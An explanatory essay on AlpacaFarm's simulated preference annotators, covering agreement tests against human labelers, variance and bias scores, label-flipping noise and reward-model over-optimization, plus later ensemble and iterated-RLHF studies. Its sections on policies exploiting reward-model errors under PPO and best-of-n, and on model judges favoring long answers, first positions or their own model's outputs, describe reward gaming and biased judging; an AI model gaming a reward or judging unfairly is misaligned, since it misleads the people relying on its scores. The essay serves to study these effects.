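In experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed the test on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people chose between the outputs of two chat models. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of the MT-Bench comparisons but didn't win against any of the three experts, so the result didn't justify replacing them. This evidence was weak because the dataset had only 120 comparisons with about two labels each, and a small sample makes the test hard to pass.

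Agreement figures also depend a lot on the form of the labels. Liu and colleagues measured nearly 80% for GPT-4o on MT-Bench with two possible labels. Calderon and colleagues got that 68% with three, the third presumably being a tie, and the extra label gives a judge one more way to be wrong.

AlpacaFarm's data was not among the ten datasets, but its published figures allow a rough estimate. Because there are only two possible labels and three remaining labelers, exactly one of the model and the person set aside matches the majority whenever they disagree. Averaged over labelers, the difference between the two rates in step 4 therefore equals the difference in human agreement between the model and the labelers. This difference is +3.5 points for AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge, about −1 for the pool and −8.4 for ChatGPT. All three are above the −10 limit set by the allowance for crowdworkers.

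They must also be above the threshold by a statistically significant margin for at least half of the individual labelers. If the labels were spread evenly over 16 people, each person would have about 160, and each comparison would have a standard error of around 5 points. The GPT-4 judge, 13.5 points above the threshold, would probably pass. The pool would be borderline, and ChatGPT would almost certainly fail. With this allowance, an annotator could pass despite being several points worse than a typical labeler, so a pass means only that the judge is good enough given its price.

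The test requires the same people to label a substantial number of items, and in crowdsourced data they often don't. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, swaps one of the three for the model's label, and compares how well the three labels agree before and after the swap. By default, a model passes if there is good statistical evidence that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%.

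Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them far newer than GPT-4, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt, so AlpacaFarm's agreement figures may not hold for other tasks, and a newer model may not meet the standard.

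One of the datasets, MultiPref, contains people's preferences between models' answers. Agreement among the human labelers was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a human label with one from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while using one from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. One modern model can therefore agree with people more than a typical human labeler does while another agrees less, much as GPT-4 and ChatGPT did in 2023.

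Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the labelers then agree too little for a pass to mean much. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Based on the 65.7% figure, any two of AlpacaFarm's labelers probably agreed on 61 to 66% of pairs, which is about 0.23 to 0.31 on the same scale and not far above the 0.2 minimum.

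Neither test can detect mistakes that models and people share, such as preferring style over accuracy. A pass can also hide differences between groups of people. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators of a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed. Only one of them passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. AlpacaFarm's 16 workers are too few for this kind of check.

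Both tests favor consistent models, because a judge that always gives the majority label passes most easily. This suits AlpacaEval's purpose. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version for researchers who want a model to reproduce how people vary, in which a model also fails if it makes the labels agree too well. AlpacaFarm's pool also had to reproduce this variation, and an agreement rate of 65% can't show whether it did.

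## Did they vary as much as people do?

AlpacaFarm found that people varied more than its evaluation pool and less than its training pool. It measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others on the same pair of responses. This happened 26% of the time for the evaluation pool, about 35% for people, 43% for the training pool and 10% for the single GPT-4 annotator. Both pools were therefore much closer to people than GPT-4 alone in how much they varied, but they may have varied on different pairs or for different reasons.

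### Two scores from four labels

These percentages are variance scores. A model's score comes from its own four labels for each pair in the cross-annotation set. The bias score is how often the model's most common choice among those labels differs from the most common choice of the four human labelers, with ties broken at random.

Four invented pairs show how the scores work:

| Pair | Four people | Four runs of the model | Bias score | Variance score, model | Variance score, people |
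|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAAB | AAAA | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | AAAA | AAAB | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | ABBB | AAAA | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | AABB | AAAB | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Average | | | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The human variance score comes from the same calculation as human agreement, so it is 100% minus 65.7%, or 34.3%. The human bias score is zero by definition, because it compares the human majority with itself.

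The bias and variance scores differ from the usual statistical measures. As the PyPI page explains, they use the most common choice instead of the average and count mismatches instead of squaring distances. Suppose 95% of people prefer answer A, while the pool picks A 55% of the time. The averages are 40 points apart, which is a large bias in the usual sense. With enough labels, however, the bias score would be zero, because A is the most common choice for both people and the pool.

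Four labels are too few for that. In this example, B would be the pool's most common choice by chance about 43% of the time. The developers therefore warn that their bias scores are probably too high.

### The scores

The AlpacaEval developers later scored more annotators on the same pairs, and the PyPI page lists the results:

| Annotator | Variance score | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 0% | 37.8% |
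| Llama 3 70B | 8.2% | 32.3% |
| AlpacaEval, first version (GPT-4) | 14.6% | 28.4% |
| Claude | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| AlpacaFarm's best GPT-4 prompt | 19.3% | 30.2% |
| Davinci003 | 22.7% | 33.8% |
| ChatGPT with a simple prompt | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| People | 34.3% | 0% |

ChatGPT had almost the same variance score as people but agreed with them the least of any annotator. Similar amounts of variation can therefore come from very different behavior.

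A low variance score makes a benchmark more repeatable, but it doesn't show good judgment, since a rule that always picks the longer answer scores zero. The developers recommend a variance score below about 20% for evaluation, and the human labelers score higher than that.

Giving people a bias score of zero makes every model look more biased than it is. If a second group of four people with the same tastes labeled each pair, their majority would often differ from the first group's by chance alone. Based on the 34.3% variance score, the second group's bias score would be between 28% and 34%, depending on how disagreement was spread over the pairs. AlpacaEval's 28.4% is at the low end of that range, so its majority choices were about as close to the human majority as another group's could be expected to be.

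Dubois and colleagues report bias scores of 0.38 for the evaluation pool, 0.35 for the training pool and 0.33 for one of their best GPT-4 annotators. The first two scores may be swapped, since randomly flipping labels makes a majority of four less reliable and should therefore give the training pool the higher score. Either way, the pool's majority choices probably differed from people's slightly more than a second human group's would have.

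The flipping almost entirely explains the training pool's variance score of 43%. Flipping a quarter of the labels in a pool with a score of 26% should raise the score to 42 or 43%. By the same calculation, flipping only 11 to 15% would have matched the human labelers' score. Dubois and colleagues chose the higher rate because of its effect on training, deliberately making the training pool noisier than the human labelers.

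### Why a judge at temperature 0 still varies

AlpacaEval's first judge ran at temperature 0, but the software reshuffled the two answers for each of the four runs. The variance score gives a rough idea of how much the order mattered. Suppose order was the only thing that changed the judge's choices. On some pairs, the judge would pick the same answer in either order, and these would contribute 0% to the score. On the others, it would pick whichever answer was in a certain position, so its choice would be random across shuffles and the pair would contribute 50%. An average of 14.6% would then mean that the judge's choice depended on the order for about 29% of pairs.

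The choices of AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 annotator could also depend on a comparison's position in its batch. The 2023 paper gives a variance score of 10% for the single GPT-4 annotator, while the PyPI page gives 19.3% for a GPT-4 annotator with the same temperature and batch size. Batch position may help explain the difference, because the two tests may have reshuffled the prompts differently. If the higher figure is used, GPT-4 alone was closer to the pool in variance than the original comparison suggests.

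This kind of variation makes labels inconsistent, as human variation does, but for a different reason. A person who reads the same two answers on another day may weigh them differently, while a judge whose choice depends on their order is often responding to something unrelated to their quality.

### Where the pool's variety comes from

Dubois and colleagues measured how often each pair of annotators in the pool agreed and plotted the rates as a heatmap with one cell per pair. The diagonal cells show how often each annotator agrees with itself.

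The 13 simulated annotators fell roughly into three groups by underlying model (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003), and those in the same group tended to agree with each other. Changing the prompt made less difference than changing the model, even though two of the GPT-4 prompts asked for opposite preferences about length.

Even this variety added less to the variance score than random flipping did. Dubois and colleagues report scores below 20% for the individual annotators. Drawing from all 13 raised the score to 26%, and the random label flipping used in the training pool added another 17 points.

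### Disagreement or inconsistency?

Human labels vary because people have different preferences and because each person is inconsistent. AlpacaFarm imitates the different preferences with a pool of simulated annotators and the inconsistency by flipping some labels. Setting the right balance between the two would have required knowing how much each contributed to the human score of 34.3%, which can't be determined from the human labels.

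*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. When half of all labels on a pair favor A, everyone may be unsure and picking at random, or half the population may always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. It is also possible that nobody has a preference and the labels exist only because the task allowed no ties. If each label comes from a different anonymous person, these three cases look the same in the data. Collecting more such labels improves the estimate of the 50% but cannot show which case is true.

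Asking the same person twice does help. Code a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1, and let m be the average label a particular person would give this pair over many occasions. Let μ be the average of m over everyone, and τ its variance between people, which measures lasting disagreement. Two labels from different people differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Two labels from the same person differ with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Subtracting gives

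$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Any two AlpacaFarm labelers probably disagreed on 34 to 39% of response pairs. If labelers had contradicted themselves on 20% of pairs when asked again, the remaining 14 to 19 percentage points would have been lasting disagreement between them. This subtraction assumes that people judge each pair afresh the second time, but those who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

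According to the PyPI page, the cross-annotation set has four labels per pair, each from a different person, which is not the design this calculation needs. Labels with worker identities could still show some lasting preferences, such as one worker choosing long answers far more often than the others. But finding such a pattern requires assumptions about what different pairs have in common, and it wouldn't measure how often the worker would change a particular choice.

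If people disagreed mostly on pairs where many labels mark one answer as only slightly better, near-ties probably explain part of the variation.

Repeat labels are not hard to collect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes monitoring annotators by showing them some pairs again and comparing their answers. At AlpacaFarm's price of $300 per 1,000 labels, labeling all 650 pairs once more would cost about $195.

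### Do they split on the same pairs?

Two annotators can have equal variance scores even if their labels vary on different pairs. Suppose people agree completely on the first 50 of 100 pairs and choose at random on the rest, while a simulator does the opposite. Both have a variance score of 25%, but the simulator's labels vary only on the pairs where people agree.

For training, which pairs the labelers split on matters more than whether the splits come from disagreement between people or inconsistency within one person. AlpacaFarm's reward models learned from one label per pair, so if labelers are assigned at random, the source of the variation doesn't change the probability of each label. A simulator that splits on the wrong pairs does change those probabilities, and the reward model then learns a weak preference where people's choices are consistent and a strong one where they vary.

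With the released data, researchers can count how the four human labels split on each pair, run the pool of simulated annotators on the same pairs and compare the splits. Dubois and colleagues compared the overall scores, which can't show whether the splits match.

The result would still be imprecise. Even if every pair were equally difficult, by chance some groups of four would agree unanimously and others would split two to two, so even a perfect simulator would show only a limited match. Collecting more simulated labels would reduce the noise in those labels, but not in the human labels.

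Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders classify the same 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided people. Clarifying an unclear set of coding rules increased agreement among people and between people and models, which suggests that ambiguity was a cause of disagreement for both. But classification depends on written definitions, whereas AlpacaFarm's guidelines told people to use their own preferences, so clearer instructions might not have reduced their disagreement as much.

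The result was weaker on preference data. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of human and model judgments on 961 MT-Bench items with more than one human judgment. The correlation was weak in most settings and absent when Llama 3.1 8B compared answers directly. Having few human labels per item may have lowered these correlations, but they give little reason to assume that AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators disagreed on the same pairs as people did.

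### Panels that share their errors

Several 2026 studies measured how much model judges differ when they work as a panel. They start by marking each judge right or wrong on every item, then calculate the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Judges with uncorrelated errors are worth k votes, and judges that always make the same errors are worth one.

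In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on natural language inference, which usually means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 items with 100 human labels each, and counted a judge as wrong if it differed from the human majority. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

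Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten judges from five small open models, each prompted in two ways, one comparing the answers directly and the other scoring them first. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer is known to be better, the average correlation was 0.21 and the panel was worth 3.5 votes. The researchers caution that the 3.5 figure describes lost statistical information and doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the panel.

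*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for e-commerce, reports a similar loss for 21 combinations of models and prompts:

| Study | Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | Language inference | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | The same 9 models | Choosing the better answer | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open models with 2 prompts each | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
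| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | E-commerce labeling | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Changing the prompts added little variety in these studies. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature to 0.5, but the panel's value stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.9. In the panel of ten, two judges with the same style of prompt made errors no more alike than two with different styles. This fits AlpacaFarm's finding that using different prompts added less variety than using different models.

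The evidence on model families is less consistent, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee variety. In *SynthAVE*, models' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli found only a small difference on language inference. Hossain and colleagues found greater similarity within families on one preference dataset and less on RewardBench.

Capability may matter more than which company made a model. The three frontier models in the table came from different companies, yet their errors were the most alike. The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised its value from 1.9 to 3.8 votes. AlpacaFarm's mixture of GPT-4 and two weaker models was therefore probably sensible. A new pool made only from the best current models could vary less,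 even if they came from more companies.

Some of the panel results don't apply to AlpacaFarm. Kohli found that the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better, which is a good reason not to pay for nine votes. But AlpacaFarm's annotators don't vote, because the software draws one for each comparison. The pool is also meant to reproduce human variation, and people share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the language inference tasks are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so a realistic pool should have some shared errors, though probably fewer than a typical panel of models.

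Random noise can make a panel appear to meet that target. If the software flipped a random quarter of each judge's labels in the panel of ten, the average error correlation would fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. The number of effective votes would double to about seven, although the noise would make every judge less accurate and add no new perspective. AlpacaFarm's label flipping has the same effect, so a human-like number of effective votes would be no better evidence than a human-like variance score that the pool disagrees the way people do.

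## Does that variation matter when models are trained on the labels?

The variation mattered in AlpacaFarm's experiments. Models trained on human labels or on the training pool's noisy labels improved for a while and then got worse. Models trained on a single GPT-4 annotator's labels kept improving throughout the range tested, and label flipping accounted for most of the difference. But Dubois and colleagues chose the flipping rate because it produced this effect, so the match with human labels is less impressive.

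### How over-optimization happens

Over-optimization sets in at the point past which a higher reward-model score goes with worse answers by the original judges. It develops in three steps:

1. The labels are limited in number and contain errors.
2. The reward model learns from them and scores some poor answers too highly.
3. PPO or best-of-n sampling favors the answers with the highest scores, so overrated answers turn up more often the harder it optimizes.

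An invented example shows how flipped labels can cause this. Suppose 100 rare flaws can spoil an answer, and each appears in 5 of 10,000 training pairs. The annotators always reject the flawed answer, but the software flips some of the labels. If it flips at least three of the five labels for a flaw, the reward model gives every answer with that flaw a top score.

With 25% of labels flipped, each flaw has about a 10% chance of winning three or more, so about ten flaws end up looking like strengths. About one answer in 400 has one of them, and best-of-n returns such an answer whenever it draws one:

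| Labels flipped | Flaws that look like strengths | Flawed answers returned, n = 16 | n = 128 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 17.5% | 4 | 2% | 12% | 64% |
| 25% | 10 | 4% | 27% | 92% |
| 35% | 24 | 9% | 54% | over 99% |

Drawing more answers also improves the best sound answer, so quality rises at first, then falls once flawed answers start to displace the sound ones. A real reward model generalizes from similar answers instead of counting wins, but can make the same kind of mistake.

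Simple random error in the scores would not be enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score R̂ that equals the true reward R plus an independent error Z. If both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected true reward at a given score is

$$E[R \mid \hat R] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\hat R$$

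If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. The true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. It can fall only if the errors are unusually large among the top-scoring answers, as they are in the example.

Optimization can eventually make answers worse even when the labels aren't noisy. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, so the labels contained no random noise. Its scores for the optimized answers still rose and then fell, because the smaller models only approximated its scoring. More training labels reduced this effect.

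They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is zero for the starting model and grows as the distribution of answers moves away from it. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,024. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). If a simulator makes β too small, the peak occurs at too large a value of d, possibly beyond the range the researchers test.

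### Three sources of labels

To see whether the source of the labels affected this peak, Dubois and colleagues compared PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration. Expert iteration uses best-of-n to answer new instructions, then fine-tunes the model on the answers it selects. They increased the number of PPO steps or the number of samples n in three setups, each with its own judge:

| Training labels | Judge of the results | Win rate as optimization increased |
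|---|---|---|
| People | People | Rose, then fell |
| Training pool, 25% of labels flipped | Evaluation pool | Rose, then fell |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | Single GPT-4 annotator | Kept rising |

PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run, whether the labels came from humans or the noisy pool. The best n for best-of-n was around 16. Expert iteration mostly leveled off.

A researcher who relied on the GPT-4 setup would have trained PPO for too long, drawn too many samples, and chosen the wrong method. Best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO with GPT-4 labels, but PPO did better with human labels.

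Each setup had its own judge, so the third result shows only that the answers kept improving by GPT-4's standards. People might have thought the same answers were getting worse.

The win-rate curves in the first two setups look similar, but the declines may also have had different causes. With noisy pool labels, the average PPO answer grew from 638 characters after 20 steps to 863 after 80. With human labels, it shrank from 683 characters after 40 steps to 496 after 200.

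It's also hard to tell how far the win rate of best-of-n fell with human labels. The AlpacaFarm paper gives a human win rate of about 51% in two places, once for n = 16 and once for n = 1,024. If both values of n are correct, the win rate barely fell between them.

### Which kind of variation mattered?

Dubois and colleagues tested the effects of the 13 annotators and the flipped labels separately, using best-of-n:

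| Annotators | No labels flipped | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 annotator | Kept rising | Rose, then fell |
| All 13 annotators | Kept rising | Rose, then fell most strongly |

Without flipping, even models trained on the full pool's labels showed no over-optimization. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistency within each person, which flipping imitates, is therefore an important part of learning from human labels.

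The experiment doesn't establish that, because flipping added more variation than the pool did, and the amount of variation may have mattered more than the kind. Flipping is also as common on easy pairs as on hard ones, which may be especially damaging.

AlpacaFarm also tested several label-flipping rates. Over-optimization appeared at 25% and 35% but not at 0% or 17.5%, and it generally grew with the rate. AlpacaFarm used 25% because it was the lowest tested rate that produced over-optimization.

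The evidence for a threshold between 17.5% and 25% is weak, partly because only one reward model was trained at each flipping rate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical labels, changing only the random seed. With no labels flipped, some of the five led to over-optimization under best-of-n, while the one with the worst validation loss did not.

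### Was the simulator tuned to show this?

The argument may be circular, because Dubois and colleagues raised the noise until over-optimization appeared, then cited this as a sign that the simulator was realistic.

AlpacaFarm attributes over-optimization to the high variation in human labels, which makes the reward model worse. The variance scores support this only in part. Flipping 17.5% of the simulated pool's labels would have made them vary slightly more than people's, yet there was no over-optimization at that rate. Matching the amount of human variation was apparently not enough to reproduce the effect. People may vary on different pairs than the pool does, or their preferences may be harder for a reward model to learn.

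The best defense of tuning the simulator to show over-optimization is that the effect had already appeared with human labels. Adjusting a simulator until it reproduces a known effect is ordinary calibration, and the test is whether it then gets other things right. AlpacaFarm chose the label-flipping rate using best-of-n, and PPO with simulated labels then peaked in the same range of steps as PPO with human labels. That is a real success, although AlpacaFarm tuned PPO separately for simulated and human labels.

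The simulator also ranked the training methods much as people did. This agreement is useful evidence too, but it depends partly on the noise, since best-of-1,024 ranked ahead of PPO with noise-free GPT-4 labels.

The simulator gives reasonable evidence that over-optimization will occur, but it is poor at predicting when it will start on a new task. A stricter test would use repeated human labels to set the flipping rate before any training, then compare the peaks on a new dataset.

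### A faithful simulator or a good model?

The noise that made the simulator more realistic also seems to have made its models worse. Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge models trained on each kind of label, again with Davinci003 as the reference:

| Model | Training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | People | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | People | 51% |
| PPO | Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
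| Starting model | No preference labels | 44% |
| PPO | Noisy pool | 43% |

The standard error of a difference between two of these win rates is about 2.4 points, so the seven-point gap between the models trained on GPT-4 labels and on noisy pool labels is probably real. The one-point gap between the noisy pool model and the starting model could easily be chance, so PPO on noisy pool labels produced no detectable improvement in human evaluations.

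The simulated judges, by contrast, gave the best PPO model trained on noisy pool labels a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 36.7% for the starting model. That 10-point gain is close to the 11-point gain that human evaluators found for PPO trained on human labels. The simulator therefore gave roughly the right estimate of how much PPO helps when the same kind of judge supplies the labels and evaluates the results, but people found the model it produced no better.

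Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Noise is a plausible cause. When two answers are close, 10,000 labels with 25% flipped carry about as much information as 2,500 with none flipped. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 noise-free comparisons. Their models and data differed from AlpacaFarm's, but AlpacaFarm's noisy training set may not have been far above a similar minimum. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that noisy preference labels lower the trained model's win rate, and that filtering labels by confidence helps with some types of noise.

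Noise can't be the whole explanation, because human labels were also noisy and produced the best model. The pool's preferences also differed from people's, and most of its annotators used weaker models than GPT-4. Human evaluations of models trained on unflipped pool labels and on flipped GPT-4 labels would help separate the effect of noise from the effect of these other differences.

For someone who wants a good model and has no human labels, a single consistent annotator is the better choice.

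A method chosen in simulation also needs retuning for human labels. In PPO, for example, the KL coefficient sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dubois and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and a tenth of that, 0.002, for simulated ones. They attribute the difference to the scale of the reward model's scores and to when training stops.

This reduces the savings from simulation. At $242 per human evaluation, trying five values of a single setting would cost $1,210, more than a third of the price of the original training labels.

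### Did the effect recur?

Several later studies using AlpacaFarm's data also found over-optimization. Most of them followed Gao and colleagues in using a gold reward model to supply the labels and judge the results, so they provide evidence about the training process but don't test whether the 13 simulated annotators behave like people.

Coste and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's reward model, trained on its human labels, as the gold model. They flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement and drew up to 12,500 answers per instruction. Over-optimization appeared with both PPO and best-of-n. Without flipping, they found it difficult to observe in best-of-n, which is consistent with AlpacaFarm's ablation. Since Gao and colleagues did observe it without noise, flipping probably makes the gold reward peak earlier, within the range that researchers can practically test.

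The 25% flip rate suits this setup better than it suited AlpacaFarm, which applied it to simulated annotators that already disagreed with one another. If a gold model is perfectly consistent, two independently flipped copies of its labels agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. That is within the 61 to 66% estimated for pairs of AlpacaFarm's human labelers.

To counter over-optimization, Coste and colleagues also trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, then used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods eliminated over-optimization in best-of-n. With PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), while a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. A plain average of the five scores did not eliminate over-optimization in best-of-n when labels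 were flipped.

Taking the lowest score helped even though all five reward models were trained on the same flipped labels. Any error that came directly from a flip would have been common to all five, and taking the lowest score would not have removed it, so many of the harmful errors must have depended on the random seed. The five models also disagreed much more when labels were flipped, which suggests that noise makes the reward model less stable as well as causing specific mistakes.

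Ensembles do not reliably prevent over-optimization. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which also used AlpacaFarm data with 25% label noise, reports that an ensemble failed to prevent it when the reward models trained for only one pass over the data, and that they needed at least three. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), both PPO and the lowest-score method over-optimized on relabeled AlpacaFarm data, and did so earlier than on a larger dataset. The paper attributes this to the smaller dataset producing a less accurate reward model.

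Collecting new labels during training helps more directly, because the reward model then learns from the kinds of answers that had scored too high because of its errors. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labeling and PPO on AlpacaFarm instructions, again with AlpacaFarm's human-label reward model as the gold standard. They describe no label flipping. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. It did not collapse in later rounds, and the best results came from training each new reward model on all the labels so far and restarting PPO from the original fine-tuned model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

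Wolf and colleagues found that continuing from the previous round's model was riskier, because models that over-optimized early often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. AlpacaFarm's standard experiment collects labels only once, so it can't show this kind of lasting damage.

The most recent work relates the safe amount of optimization to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did not use AlpacaFarm. They prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

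$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The same form holds for noisy labels, although the guaranteed improvement then depends on the noise level. It also fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1 when n is large, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels. The formula doesn't give the starting point, so researchers still need some trustworthy judgments of the finished answers to find the peak.

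## Which answers did they favor, and could the bias be removed?

The simulated annotators favored long answers and answers with lists about as strongly as the human labelers did. They also had two biases of their own, toward whichever answer came first and toward answers from their own model or a related one. Shuffling the answers keeps their order from helping either model on average. A statistical correction from 2024 removes much of the advantage of long answers, but probably also some of the credit they deserve. AlpacaEval doesn't correct for the preference for related models.

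### Tastes shared with the labelers

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues measured how often people and simulated annotators chose the longer answer, and how often they chose one that contained a list. According to the PyPI page, AlpacaEval's developers later considered length only when the answers differed by more than 30 characters, and lists only when exactly one answer had one.

| Who chose | Longer answer | Answer with a list |
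|---|---|---|
| People, AlpacaFarm's count | 62% | 69% |
| Simulated annotators, AlpacaFarm's count | 64% | 63% |
| People, AlpacaEval's count | 64% | 61% |
| AlpacaEval's first GPT-4 judge | 68% | 69% |

Simulated annotators and people had similar figures for length in both counts. Simulated annotators liked lists less than people did in AlpacaFarm's count but more in AlpacaEval's. The human figure for lists also differed by eight points between the two counts, so it is unclear from these data which group likes lists more.

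AlpacaFarm benefited when its simulated annotators shared human preferences. If people reward long answers, a simulator should too, so that models trained in simulation pick up the same habits as models trained on human labels. Answers did get longer, from an average of 278 characters for the starting model to 570 with best-of-16 and 637 after PPO. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting model named them in one sentence. After PPO, it wrote a numbered list and explained each cause.

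The strength of the preference depended on the prompt as well as the model:

| Annotator | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79% |
| Vicuna's judge (GPT-4) | 74% |
| Aviary's GPT-4 prompt, with shuffling and a lower temperature | 73% |
| Aviary (GPT-4) | 70% |
| AlpacaEval, first version (GPT-4) | 68% |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 65% |
| People | 64% |
| AlpacaFarm's best GPT-4 prompt | 60% |
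| ChatGPT with a simple prompt | 59% |

GPT-4 alone ranged from 60% to 74% in how often it picked the longer answer. The developers recommend an annotator that does so less than about 70% of the time, but a low rate doesn't by itself make an annotator good. ChatGPT has the lowest rate in the table partly because it was close to guessing, and random guessing would pick the longer answer 50% of the time.

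Preferring the longer answer more than 50% of the time doesn't prove bias, since the longer answer may be better. The developers suspected that the human preference for length came from how they had collected the labels rather than from a true human bias. A crowdworker who spends about 37 seconds comparing two answers may well use length as a shortcut.

### Always picking the longer answer

A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a human labeler and 57.3% for ChatGPT.

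The rule was much worse than ChatGPT at ranking models, although it agreed with people more often on individual pairs. The developers compared each ranking with the human one using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The rule scored 0.27 and ChatGPT scored 0.72.

The two results are compatible. Length is a useful clue within a pair because the shorter answer often leaves something out. But the rule's win rate for a model is the share of instructions on which that model wrote more than the reference model, so it mostly measures how wordy the model is, and a weak model can be wordy. The ranking covered only nine models, so the 0.27 correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.8. Even so, an annotator could clearly reach an agreement rate in the low sixties by responding only to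 length.

### The answer that comes first

According to Dubois and colleagues, both humans and simulated annotators preferred longer answers, but only the simulated annotators preferred the answer shown first. Shuffling the order of the answers prevents this bias from favoring one model, although the judge still chooses some answers for their position rather than their quality.

Suppose a judge always picks the first answer on a share s of the pairs, and the evaluated model wins a share w of the rest. With shuffling, its expected win rate is

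$$(1-s)\,w + \frac{s}{2}$$

AlpacaEval's first judge may have chosen by answer order in about 29% of pairs. Suppose it always picked the first answer in those pairs and preferred the evaluated model in 70% of the rest. The model's win rate would then be 79% if its answer always came first, 50% if it always came second, and 64% if the order were shuffled. Shuffling makes the comparison fair but pulls every win rate toward 50%, so a 10-point gap between two models would shrink to about 7 points.

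*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from 2026 language models used as judges, and none of the five it tested showed a meaningful amount. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a strategy for correcting the bias, based on swapping the answers' positions, made three judges significantly less accurate on adversarial pairs, by 11 points for GPT-4o.

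### Answers from the same or a related model

Simulated annotators also preferred answers from the model they were built on. Dubois and colleagues limited the effect in AlpacaFarm by training all the methods they compared on the same data, so any preference for that data's style would help each method about equally. The bias could still affect comparisons with outside models such as ChatGPT.

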